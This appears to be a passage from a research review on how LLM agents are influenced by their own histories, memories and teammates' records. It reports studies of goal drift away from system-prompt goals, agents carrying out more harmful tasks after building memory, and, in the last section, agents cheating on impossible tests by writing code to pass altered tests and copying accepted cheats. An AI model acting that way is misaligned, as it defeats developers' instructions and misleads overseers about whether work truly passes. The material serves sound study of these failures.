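Gemma 3 models became less accurate after a history of errors even when asked to think step by step. However, the researchers had to write the earlier reasoning themselves, which makes the test less natural.

Two other remedies had mixed results. One was an instruction in the prompt to recheck the previous total before each turn. This made the Gemma 3 models more accurate at first, but the checks filled the context and accuracy then collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing and sometimes made mistakes in the checks. The other remedy was a sliding window, which keeps only the most recent turns in the context. The smaller the window, the longer Gemma 3 12B stayed accurate. This works here because the model needs only the last total from its history, but an agent repairing a program may need something it read fifty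 steps ago.

Sinha and colleagues also read failed runs from three agent benchmarks, looking for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes. They estimate that something similar to self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). These figures may be too high, because an agent can also repeat a mistake if it misunderstood the task from the start.

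### Old errors and new ones

A rising error rate alone does not show self-conditioning. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-8B without reasoning, on 400 records given one at a time. For each record, the model had to state how many records it had seen so far, add two numbers, copy a code, and flag the code if it had appeared before. Serval scored each task separately over 20 runs.

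The count was right in all 8,000 steps, and the error rate for sums and codes stayed near 0.4%. Only the flagging of repeated codes clearly deteriorated. Its rate of first errors rose from 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second, partly because some of the later repeats were up to 300 steps apart and partly because the model began to flag new codes as repeats. When Serval counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind in the history, the rate still rose from 3 errors in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385. These numbers are small, but they suggest that some late errors did not result from earlier ones.

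An old error can also persist without causing new ones. At about step 100, Serval changed the count in the model's latest answer to ten more than the true number. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting correctly from the wrong number. The task required it to continue from its previous count, so this is hardly imitation of carelessness. When each later message began with the true count, the model returned to it within two steps in every run.

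In another test, irrelevant text before every message caused counting errors in 15 of 20 runs. Repeating the true count before every message prevented all of these errors. Giving the true count only once, after the first error, worked less well. It restored the correct count for at least five steps in 8 of 15 runs, and in 4 of those 8 the model later miscounted again.

Agents also repeat actions that have just failed. Agent software usually adds a failed tool call and its error message to the context, on the assumption that the model will avoid the call next time. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, found that six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, became more likely to repeat the call. Given four possible actions, the models assigned the failed call a probability of 6% before the attempt and 54% after reading the record of its failure.

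That record puts the wording of the call into the context and also marks the call as a failure. Gumaan separated the two effects by replacing the error message with a neutral acknowledgment. Let *a* be the failed call, *C* the context before it, *e* the error message and *n* the neutral one. The change in the log-probability of repeating the call is then

$$\log\frac{\pi(a \mid C,a,e)}{\pi(a \mid C)} = \log\frac{\pi(a \mid C,a,n)}{\pi(a \mid C)} + \log\frac{\pi(a \mid C,a,e)}{\pi(a \mid C,a,n)}$$

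The first term on the right is the effect of having the call's wording in the context, and the second is the effect of learning that the call failed. The wording accounted for 83% of the total. The error message made repetition slightly more likely for tool calls and slightly less likely for program repair.

The remedies that worked changed the wording of the failed attempt in the context. Describing the failure without quoting the call removed 76% of the effect, while telling the model not to repeat the call didn't reduce it. Deleting the failed attempt and trying again made exact repetition 2.6 times as common, because it returned the model to the same context that had produced the failure. Much larger models may well make better use of error messages, so these proportions may not apply to frontier agents.

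Larger models do repeat wrong answers, at least in chat. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) put a wrong answer into a conversation, as the user's suggestion or as the assistant's own earlier reply, and then asked the same question again. The performance of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by 38% on spatial mathematics problems and 40% on programming. Smaller models did worse as the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five. A model could fail here simply by repeating what it read, unlike in the running-sum task.

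Training can reduce this vulnerability. Nam and colleagues added conversations with invented mistakes to the reinforcement learning of small models. In bad contexts, these models performed 43–60% better than models given the same training without those conversations. Ackerman and Panickssery similarly trained a model to resist harmful examples.

### Goal drift

Besides failing at the task, as in the errors above, an agent may stop pursuing the goal it received, which researchers call goal drift. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) studied this in a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, told the agent either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The simulation offered profitable stocks with high emissions and unprofitable ones with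 low emissions, so the agent had to choose between the goals.

In one setting, the agent read news articles and investor emails that encouraged it to change its priorities but never directly instructed it to. All four models tested, from the Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o families, drifted from their original goal. Explicitly telling them to ignore the competing goal nearly eliminated the drift.

Drift was harder to prevent when agents had to change goals. They were instructed to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then return to reducing emissions. The longer they pursued profit, the more they drifted afterward, mostly by failing to sell stocks they had already bought. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always went back to buying low-emission stocks, though after 64 steps under added pressure it kept many of its earlier purchases.

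Arike and colleagues suspected that the agents were continuing the pattern of their own earlier trades. They tested this and the main alternatives by changing the first phase in four ways:

| Change | Explanation it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the first phase with one long message repeating a single token | The instructions are too far back in the context | Much less drift, hardly rising with length |
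| Delete the history but keep the stocks | The portfolio has become too complex | No rise in drift with a longer first phase |
| Replace the agent's messages and tool results with random strings | The agent follows whatever pattern its replies show | Drift rises with the number of strings |
| Swap the histories of the strongest and weakest models | Good reasoning in the history keeps an agent on course | Weaker model drifts less, stronger model more |

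The first two results are the most informative because they show that neither a long context nor a complicated portfolio was enough to produce the drift, which leaves the content of the earlier steps as the most likely cause. The random strings are weaker evidence. Most of the correlations with the original drift were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the result only suggestive. An agent that copies random strings also can't trade, so it gets a high drift score without having adopted another goal. The effects of swapping histories were also mostly not significant, and a large gap between the two models remained whichever history they were given, so their training still mattered a great deal.

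### Inherited goal drift

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the simulation with newer models, using a drift score that can return to zero if the agent recovers:

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\left(\frac{B_{\text{system}} - B_{\text{misaligned}}}{B_{\text{total}}}\right)$$

$B_{\text{system}}$ is the amount invested at step *t* in stocks that fit the goal in the system prompt, $B_{\text{misaligned}}$ is the amount in stocks that conflict with it, and $B_{\text{total}}$ is the whole budget. The score is 0 when all the money is in stocks that fit the goal and 1 when it is all in stocks that conflict with it. An agent with 80% in the first group and 20% in the second scores 0.2. If it leaves that 20% uninvested instead, it scores 0.1, so an agent can score above 0 without buying any stocks that conflict with its goal.

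Over 30 steps of pressure alone, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini drifted little or not at all from its assigned goal. Menon and colleagues then tested conditioning, in which a model starts from a context that already contains a trajectory. They let GPT-4o-mini drift for 30 steps and had each newer model take over for ten more. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the pressure, now mostly continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

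A second test, goal reversal, used each model's own history. The model pursued profit for 15 steps. The researchers then edited the original system prompt to make low emissions the goal, without adding a message to announce the change, and let the model continue for ten more steps. They counted a run as a successful switch if the average drift from the old goal was above 0.8. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit.

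The researchers also checked how well each model obeyed its system prompt when there was no history to follow. They asked for profit in the system prompt and for low emissions in a user message directly after it. The table compares the three tests.

| Model | Takes over from GPT-4o-mini | Switches after its own history | Obeys system prompt over user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | resists drift | yes | always |
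| GPT-5-mini | resists drift | yes | always |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | adopts drift | yes | rarely |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | names right goal, pursues it poorly | yes | rarely |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not consistently resistant | no | rarely |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | names right goal, pursues it poorly | mostly | more often than without reasoning |
| Qwen3-235B | adopts drift | no | more often than all but the GPT-5 models |

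How well a model obeyed the system prompt was a poor predictor of whether it resisted drift. Qwen3-235B obeyed the prompt better than any model outside the GPT-5 family, yet it adopted the drift and failed to switch goals. The Gemini models usually sided with the user over the system prompt but switched reliably when the prompt changed. Tests that use a contrary instruction therefore seem to measure something different from tests that use a history of contrary actions. Menon and colleagues had expected models to be more easily led by their own messages than by another model's, but Gemini 2.5 Flash was more easily led by another model's. The two tests differ in too many other ways to settle the question.

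The models may instead have drifted because they misread an ambiguous goal. With the system prompt from the original study, agents often described the right goal but still scored above zero. Menon and colleagues compared prompts with and without an explicit requirement to use the entire budget, including money already invested in stocks. The explicit version made GPT-5-mini consistently resistant to drift. It made little difference to most of the other models, and Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted slightly more with it. Since the main experiments used the explicit version, this ambiguity doesn't explain the drift in those experiments.

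Other explanations are possible. The simulation praised agents that had begun to drift, so the new model may have taken the history as a sign that it was allowed to continue, as well as a pattern to copy. Vaid's agents likewise copied cheating more often when the record showed no penalty for it. The new model also inherited the old portfolio. When the goal changed after 32 steps in one version, most models put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the wrong ones, and only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero. That looks more like neglecting an existing problem than imitating earlier purchases. In the pressure test, every model continued from the same GPT-4o-mini trajectory.

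The effect also depended on the task. In a simulated emergency room, the system prompt told agents to treat insured patients first, while messages and patient deaths pushed them to prioritize medical need instead. The drift score was the share of possible patient pairs that agents put in the wrong order. Of the models that took over from GPT-4o-mini under this pressure, only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably. Menon and colleagues think the simpler task made it easier to recover, but the models may also have had different preferences about the two goals.

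These results are for models released in 2025 or earlier. Later work has tested newer models on histories that contain errors, but it used different tasks, so it doesn't show whether the newest models still inherit drift.

### Trimming, compressing and correcting the history

If an agent's earlier steps cause it to make mistakes, the obvious remedy is to remove some of them from its context. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways of managing the history on eight tasks, including mazes, web shopping and games. The first keeps everything, and the second keeps the last six rounds. The third, called clipping, lets the history grow to twelve rounds and then cuts it back to one. The fourth does the same but adds a written summary of what it cuts. The table shows the average scores.

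| Model | Everything | Last six rounds | Clipping | Clipping with summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.9 | 68.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 59.2 | 57.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 71.1 | 67.5 |

Keeping the full history gave the worst average results for all three models. Summaries gave no benefit beyond that of clipping, so Wan and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit of summarizing comes from removing the agent's old replies. However, GPT-4o-mini did best with its full history on two of the eight tasks, household chores and web shopping.

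Wan and colleagues attribute the harm to imitation because of the models' attention patterns. While writing the tenth token of a reply, for example, a model attended unusually strongly to tokens near the tenth position in its earlier replies, as it might if it were using them as templates. As the history grew longer, its attention to its own replies increased, while its attention to the user's messages stayed roughly stable. These patterns suggest imitation, but as Sabry and Belz showed for induction heads, copying activity in a model doesn't prove that copying caused its behavior.

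The same researchers trained models to counter this effect. They had a model choose an action once with a long history and once with a short one, then trained it to prefer the choice it made with the short history. With clipping, this training raised Qwen3-8B's average from 68.9 to 72.5 without any information about which actions were right. Llama's average rose by less than a point.

Trimming the history can also help a newer model abandon a bad plan. *Understanding and Exploiting Initialization Anchoring Weakness in Feedback-Based Agent Planning* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 agents with a wrong direction planted early in their work. The wrong direction survived to the final decision in 43.5% of cases with the full history, 30.7% when each round included only the previous round, and 27.2% when neutral text replaced the earlier content supporting that direction.

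Correcting an agent's history is riskier than trimming it, because the agent also uses that history to track what it has done. For *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) collected 319 cases in which an agent filling in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan, had entered a wrong value. They restored each case exactly, edited the history but not the grid, and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue. They scored each run by the share of the next few unfinished squares that were right at the end.

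| Edit to the history | Squares right |
|---|---|
| No edit | 50% |
| Added note with no useful information | 51% |
| Added note identifying the error and giving the right value | 66% |
| Agent's wrong entry rewritten as the right one | 44% |

The last edit made the agent appear to have entered the right value, yet it hurt performance. It should have helped if the models were simply copying values from the history. The models may have treated the square as finished and left the wrong value in the grid. That would explain only part of the loss, since most of it was on other squares, and Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for the rest. The last two edits are also not perfectly comparable, because the truthful note came from the user, while the rewritten entry appeared as the agent's own action.

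In a second experiment, an agent changed a database, and the researchers then either left the change in place or undid it. The agent's history contained either a confirmation or an error message. The wording of each message was the same whether or not the change remained. When the change had been undone, agents completed 28% of tasks with the false confirmation and 45% with the error message. When the change was still in place, they completed 49% with the true confirmation and 38% with the error message. In six of the eight models tested, the effect of the confirmation clearly depended on whether the change was in place. The error message also stated that no data had changed, which may account for part of the difference.

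Correcting the history helped in the running-sum task partly because the total existed only in the text, so correcting the text also corrected the agent's work. When the work is in files or databases, editing the history doesn't fix it, so software that compresses or tidies an agent's history has to keep a record of any error that still needs fixing.

Agents often fix their own errors without help. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,259 recorded benchmark runs and found 1,403 errors, of which the agents corrected 725. Agents corrected 55% of the errors in a benchmark of computer tasks and 33% in one of web tasks, though the two benchmarks were run with different models. In 172 cases, the agent recovered without any visible sign that it had noticed the error. An error therefore doesn't make further errors inevitable, but it may still make them more likely,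 even when the agent recovers from it.

None of these studies isolates self-conditioning or inherited drift in logs from agents in real use. Errors might cluster in such logs, but a difficult stretch of a task could also cause that. To separate these causes, researchers would need to restore an agent to the same point in a task several times and change only its history.

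## How records of earlier tasks shape new ones

An agent's steps normally leave its context when a task ends. If the agent has a memory, its software can store those steps and bring them back when a similar task arrives. Both mistakes and good solutions can then affect later tasks as well as later steps of the same task.

### The memory cycle

Suppose a hospital's agent answers questions about patient records by writing short programs, and a doctor asks how many patients received a certain drug last year. The agent's software passes the question to an encoder, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The software compares the embedding *u* of the new question with the embedding *v* of each question in memory, usually by cosine similarity:

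$$\text{sim}(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The value is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The software picks the few past questions with the highest values and adds them to the context as exemplars, along with the programs the agent wrote for them. The agent then writes its new program and gives its answer, and the software decides whether to store the result. If it does, the agent's output becomes an exemplar for later tasks.

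The search finds earlier tasks that look like the new one, whether or not the agent solved them correctly. Luo and colleagues point out that outdated knowledge often fails without warning because it still looks relevant.

### Experience-following

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied this cycle in three agents, mostly using GPT-4o-mini. The hospital agent described above is based on one of them. Another plans a car's path over the next few seconds, and the third identifies attacks in network traffic.

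For each task, the researchers measured how similar it was to the retrieved tasks and how similar the agent's output was to the stored output. For the hospital agent, they compared questions by cosine similarity and programs with a plagiarism detector. For the network agent, they compared traffic features one by one and answers by their embeddings. For the driving agent, they converted the distance between two paths into a score that equals 1 when the paths are identical:

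$$\text{output similarity} = e^{-\gamma \lVert v_1 - v_2 \rVert^2}$$

Here $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the paths, and γ, which the researchers set to 1, controls how fast the score falls with distance. In all three agents, the running averages of input and output similarity rose together. Xiong and colleagues call this the experience-following property and also found it when GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3 ran the driving agent.

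This correlation is weak evidence of copying. Two questions about prescriptions need similar programs, so the outputs would resemble each other even if the agent ignored its memory. Running averages can also exaggerate the connection, because any two quantities that rise as the memory fills will appear related. For the driving agent, the paper's appendix defines output similarity as the closeness of the planned path to the correct one. Taken literally, this measures accuracy rather than resemblance to the retrieved record.

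Testing whether a model copies from a record of earlier attempts requires comparing the same task with and without that record. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) made this comparison on programming problems in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*. They collected ten attempts at each problem from Qwen-3.5-9B and counted how often a new program had the same structure as one of them. The rate was 16.3% when the model saw only the problem and 34.3% when it also saw the attempts. Showing the attempts roughly doubled the rate, so about half of the matches would have occurred without them.

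Kwon and colleagues also tested what reduces this repetition. The repetition rate was 30.5% when each attempt was shown with its true score. Labeling every attempt a failure lowered it to about 27%, and telling the model to try something different had almost no effect. Moving the best attempt to the end of the list had a larger effect, raising the share of programs matching it from 3.0% to 13.2%. Replacing the attempts with written summaries cut the repetition rate to about 12%, below the rate with no memory. These results come from a mid-size model making repeated attempts at one problem. The rates may not carry over to agents, whose memory usually returns records of other tasks.

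### What stored mistakes cost

If agents follow their records, the quality of those records should affect how well the agents perform. Xiong and colleagues compared four policies, each starting from the same memory of 100 to 180 records. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed successfully.

| What the software stored | Hospital agent | Driving agent | Network agent |
|---|---|---|---|
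| Nothing new | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Everything | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Results a language model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Results that passed a check against the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Storing every new task record worked worse than storing none, though the difference was clear for only two of the three agents. Storing only the records that passed a strict check worked best for all three, but that check, which Xiong and colleagues used to stand in for a human reviewer, relied on knowing the correct answers. A cheaper check by a language model helped the hospital agent a great deal but left the driving agent worse off than with its original memory.

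To measure the harm from mistakes in the records, the researchers reran the driving agent with the same retrieved tasks but replaced its own stored paths with the correct ones. The agent immediately did better under every storage policy. This advantage then grew when the software stored everything or only what a language model approved. Under strict selection, the advantage gradually shrank, and by the end of the run the agent did better with its own approved paths than with the correct ones. Adding random errors to a fixed memory also lowered performance within 500 tasks.

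This comparison is much better evidence than the correlation, because the retrieved tasks stayed the same and only the stored answers changed. It still doesn't show that the agent reproduced each particular mistake, because a wrong record can also do harm by replacing a useful one.

A simple calculation shows how such errors can feed on themselves. Suppose the agent retrieves one record at random for each task. It fails with probability $e_g$ after reading a correct record and $e_b$ after reading a wrong one. If a share *x* of the records is wrong, its failure rate is

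$$E = e_g + (e_b - e_g)\,x$$

If the software stores everything, new records eventually make up nearly the whole memory, so *x* approaches *E*. The failure rate then settles at

$$E = \frac{e_g}{1 - (e_b - e_g)}$$

With invented values of 20% for $e_g$ and 70% for $e_b$, the agent ends up failing 40% of the time, twice as often as with a memory of correct records. A filter that catches 80% of the wrong results would lower this to about 23%. A filter that tends to miss the mistakes the agent tends to make would help much less.

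Software can also delete records based on the results they lead to when reused. Xiong and colleagues removed records that the agent had retrieved at least five times with poor results on average. When they judged the results against the correct answers, the deletions raised the hospital agent's success from 38.9% to 42.7% and the network agent's from 63.3% to 67.7%. When a language model judged the results, the network agent's success fell from 60.7% to 53.1%. Deleting records that the agent hadn't retrieved recently cut the hospital agent's memory from 1,012 records to 302 without lowering its accuracy.

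Many of the records with poor results came from tasks that closely resembled the new ones, but the agent's outputs did not resemble the stored outputs. Xiong and colleagues call this misaligned experience replay. An agent therefore won't always follow a record, even one from a very similar task.

### Faulty rules that return

Trajectories are long, so many systems store short lessons that a model has inferred from them. Usually the only feedback is whether the agent succeeded, so the model's account of which actions made the difference is a guess. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the household tasks in ALFWorld. One memory contained the rule that a task involving a lamp is finished once the object is beside the lit lamp. The trajectory from which the rule was inferred contradicted it, and an agent that followed the rule failed a task it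 could solve without memory.

Deleting a rule like this may not be enough, according to *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026). An agent that reads the lamp rule may stop working too early, and the software may store that trajectory. A model that later looks for lessons in the stored trajectories may infer the same rule again, even if someone has deleted the original. Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction.

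Four kinds of memory were tested on ALFWorld, the shopping benchmark WebShop, and ScienceWorld, a set of simulated school science experiments. One memory kept raw trajectories, another kept inferred rules, and a third kept both. The fourth kept only trajectories, but the agent could use them to write guidance for the current task. It discarded this guidance afterward. The table shows the percentage of new tasks completed after ten rounds of building the memory, with an agent without memory for comparison.

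| Model and benchmark | No memory | Raw trajectories | Stored rules | Both | Temporary guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 29.3 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 33.3 | 54.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 33.3 | 45.3 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 46.3 |
| Llama-4-Scout, ScienceWorld | 9.4 | 20.0 | 18.9 | 7.2 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 70.4 | 84.4 | 84.7 | 81.9 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 36.0 | 50.7 | 38.3 | 47.0 | 54.0 |
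| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ScienceWorld | 27.2 | 43.8 | 34.0 | 36.3 | 52.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B, ALFWorld | 72.7 | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.3 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B, WebShop | 43.3 | 48.0 | 45.3 | 51.3 | 53.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B, ScienceWorld | 44.2 | 51.7 | 46.7 | 56.3 | 54.1 |

Adding rules to the trajectories lowered success in seven of the nine settings. On every benchmark, Llama did worse with both rules and trajectories than with either alone, and on ScienceWorld it did worse than with no memory. Only Gemma gained from having both, on WebShop and ScienceWorld. On ScienceWorld this combination gave the highest average of all, but it led temporary guidance by only 2.2 points, well within the variation between runs.

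Temporary guidance may also work well because it is discarded after each task. For each new task, the software looks up what worked on similar past tasks, then either shows the model those trajectories or has it turn them into action patterns, a plan or a list of mistakes to avoid. To isolate the effect of storage, Wang and colleagues compared this system with a version that kept the guidance for later tasks. Keeping it lowered Llama's success rate from 54.7% to 26.7% on ALFWorld and from 46.3% to 34.0% on WebShop. Qwen's success rate fell by 3.3 and 6.7 points, respectively.

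There is less evidence that errors in earlier rules carry over into new ones. Wang and colleagues flagged a rule as suspect if agents that retrieved it succeeded less often than agents that didn't, by at least five percentage points. They then traced each new rule's ancestors, the rules that had been in context when the agent produced the trajectories behind it. In most of the six settings, rules with a suspect ancestor were more likely to be suspect themselves, with a gap of up to 55 percentage points. Hard tasks could produce the same pattern without inheritance, because agents succeed less often on them, so both earlier and later rules about those tasks would tend to be flagged. Wang and colleagues present the finding only as an association.

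Lee and colleagues got much better results from stored lessons, which raised the success rate of an agent using DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 79.5% to 87.0% across eight sets of tasks. The lessons all came from trajectories of agents without memory, so no faulty rule could have shaped those trajectories. This fits with error reproduction, though the two studies also used different models and ways of writing lessons.

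The success rate rose further, to 90.2%, when the agent could follow links from each lesson back to the trajectory it came from. The agent opened these sources more often on hard tasks (44% of runs) than on easy ones (22%). Failures due to wrong or inapplicable lessons fell from 26 with lessons alone to 13 with the links.

Lee and colleagues also examined 355 cases, from five memory systems, in which an agent failed a task it had solved three times out of three without memory. A language model compared the failed and successful runs. It traced 52% of the failures to a stored item that the agent had followed and found no connection to memory in the other 48%. In 20% of all the cases, the stored item itself was wrong. Some failures happen by chance. When the researchers reran the agent without memory, it failed 9.7% of the tasks it usually solved. With linked lessons it failed only 4.5%, so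 memory can also make an agent more reliable.

### Whether agents use what the lessons say

An agent may benefit from having lessons in its context even when their content matters little. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by tampering with agents' memories. Emptying the stored trajectories or swapping in trajectories from unrelated tasks usually reduced performance sharply, while corrupting the lessons or replacing them with irrelevant statements or strings of symbols usually changed it little. Newer models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 showed the same difference. In one system that stored only lessons, removing them reduced performance on web tasks, but replacing them with symbols often did not.

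Neither kind of record mattered much when the model could rely on knowledge stored in its weights. On one set of factual questions, Qwen3-32B scored 62 with its memory intact and 63 to 65 with the various forms of tampering. This agrees with the earlier finding that context has less influence where the model learned more in training.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the weak effect of lessons partly to vagueness. An experiment by Wang and colleagues supports this explanation, because it used specific rules and found that their content mattered. GPT-5.5 wrote a correct and an incorrect version of each rule for 30 tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. Qwen3-Coder-Next completed 23% of the tasks without rules, 40% with the correct rules and 20% with the incorrect ones. The drop from 23% to 20% is only about one task, so the experiment is stronger evidence that correct rules help than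 that incorrect ones hurt.

### Harmless records and harmful requests

Records of earlier tasks can change an agent's behavior in ways that none of the records demonstrates. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents build up lessons from ordinary web tasks, with nothing planted in their memories, and then gave them harmful tasks. The table shows the percentage of harmful tasks the agents carried out. The last column shows the results when extra instructions of the same length replaced the lessons.

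| Model | Before building memory | With lessons | With extra instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |

The longer context was therefore not the cause. The researchers read the cases in which an agent switched from a safe response to an unsafe one, and attributed most of them to lessons that describe how to get things done but rarely when to stop. Retrieving more of these lessons made GPT-4o's behavior less safe, although each one was harmless. If this is imitation, the agents were imitating a general readiness to act, since the records contained no harmful behavior to copy.

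Adding records of refusals reduced the problem, but the agents then refused some harmless tasks too. The control with extra instructions doesn't show whether the specific advice in the lessons mattered, because unrelated lessons written in the same style might have had a similar effect.

### Training agents to use their records

So far the models' weights have stayed fixed while their memories changed. Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, trained models to use retrieved trajectories better. They divided the task types in ALFWorld into easy and hard. Before this training, Ministral 3-8B completed none of the hard tasks without records, 7% with four trajectories of easy tasks in context, and 63% with four of hard tasks. A scripted expert produced the trajectories, so the model was reading good demonstrations of the kind of task it faced.

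The researchers then trained four models on the easy tasks only. Ordinary training presented each task by itself, while the other version included two retrieved trajectories with each task. The table shows the percentage of hard tasks the models completed.

| Model | Untrained, with records | Ordinary training, no records | Ordinary training, records added at test | Trained with records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
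| Ministral 3-8B | 47.5 | 34.4 | 67.2 | 88.5 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 4.9 | 1.6 | 3.3 | 73.8 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 70.5 | 21.3 | 70.5 | 90.2 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B-1M | 54.1 | 23.0 | 68.9 | 91.8 |

With the same records available at test time, Gemma completed 3.3% of the hard tasks after ordinary training and 73.8% after training with records. How much an agent benefits from exemplars therefore depends heavily on its training. In the belief-dynamics formula, the effect of training with records would appear as a higher γ for useful exemplars, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery lowered γ for harmful ones. The gains were smaller on ScienceWorld, where Ministral improved from 28.1% to 42.2% and Gemma didn't improve at all.

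Training with records seems to teach an agent to do more than replay them. In one test, the agent's only record was its own first attempt at the same task. All of Ministral's first attempts at the hard ALFWorld tasks had failed, yet the version trained with records did substantially better on its second attempts. On ScienceWorld, however, reading its own first attempts made it worse. The study tested only one retry, so it doesn't show what happens as an agent's own attempts accumulate over hundreds of tasks.

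Adding memory during training can make an agent less successful. In *MemHarness*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning without any memory, which raised its success to 76.4% on ALFWorld and 66.1% on WebShop. Combining the same training with two existing memory systems gave 52.0% and 54.5% on ALFWorld, and 37.5% and 46.9% on WebShop. Their own method adds a step between retrieval and action, in which the model compares the situation each lesson came from with the present one, then adapts or rejects the lesson. The reward came almost entirely from completing the task, so nobody had to label which lessons applied. This agent reached 85.2% on ALFWorld and 75.6% on WebShop.

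*MemComposer* (2026) leaves the acting model unchanged and trains a separate model to choose which records enter the context, how many, and in what order. The acting model tries the task several times with each selection, and the results are used to train the selecting model. This adapts the context to the acting model's existing tendency to copy.

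## How agents copy other agents' rule-breaking

Agents that work in a team can copy from one another as well as from their own records. In a mathematics experiment at Google DeepMind, one of 100 agents found that it could get a false proof accepted by changing what a theorem's symbols meant. The platform saved every accepted proof in a shared library. Agents looking there for good technique found the fake proofs instead, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. tbreak reports that agents cleared the last 34 problems within 27 minutes, although about 24% of the agents audited the fake proofs, warned their peers or filed complaints.

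The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a case in which agents picked up exploits from a message board. It notes that the agents would probably not have found the board unless they were already exploring ways to cheat. Incidents like this don't show how much of the cheating was copying, because agents that come across an exploit may already be looking for one. To measure copying, a researcher has to decide which agents see a cheat.

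### An impossible test and a record of teammates' work

Vaid did this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, fixing the design and analysis of each experiment before running it. The problems come from *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), which makes programming problems impossible by changing a test's expected answer. In one problem, the program has to count the integers in a range that have a certain property. The right count for one test is 2, but the altered test expects 3, so any program that passes it violates the specification.

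Each agent could read and write files, run the visible tests and submit its work, with up to 20 tool calls. The instructions in every condition forbade changing or bypassing the tests and writing code for particular test inputs. They also told the agent to write "ABORT" and explain if it could not complete the task. An agent could therefore report the fault, submit a correct program that failed the test, or cheat, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. A detector flagged likely cheats, and language models that weren't given the experimental condition then read the flagged code.

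Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When these agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 for three rounds. After each round, the software added every agent's code to a shared file and labeled it accepted if it had passed the visible tests. In the first round, when the file was empty, 33% cheated, mainly because the team instructions included a sentence stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted. In later rounds, 4% of agents who saw only honest work cheated, compared with 94% of those who saw cheating code labeled accepted.

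This gap may overstate the effect of seeing a cheat. Agents may be more likely to cheat on some problems than on others, and teams that saw only honest work were working on problems where nobody had cheated so far. That could explain why their cheating rate was so far below the first round's 33%, though honest examples may also have discouraged cheating. In most later experiments, Vaid avoided this difficulty by planting the record and changing one feature at a time. The table shows the percentage of agents that cheated for each number of accepted cheats in the planted record.

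| Model | No cheat | One cheat | Three cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 86 | 94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17 | 58 | 68 |

The first cheat had most of the effect. In the belief-dynamics formula of Bigelow and colleagues, these figures imply a discount α of about 0.8 for both GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Terra, though three measurements are too few to test the formula. The measurements do suggest that one example can have most of the influence of several, at least when it comes with the system's approval.

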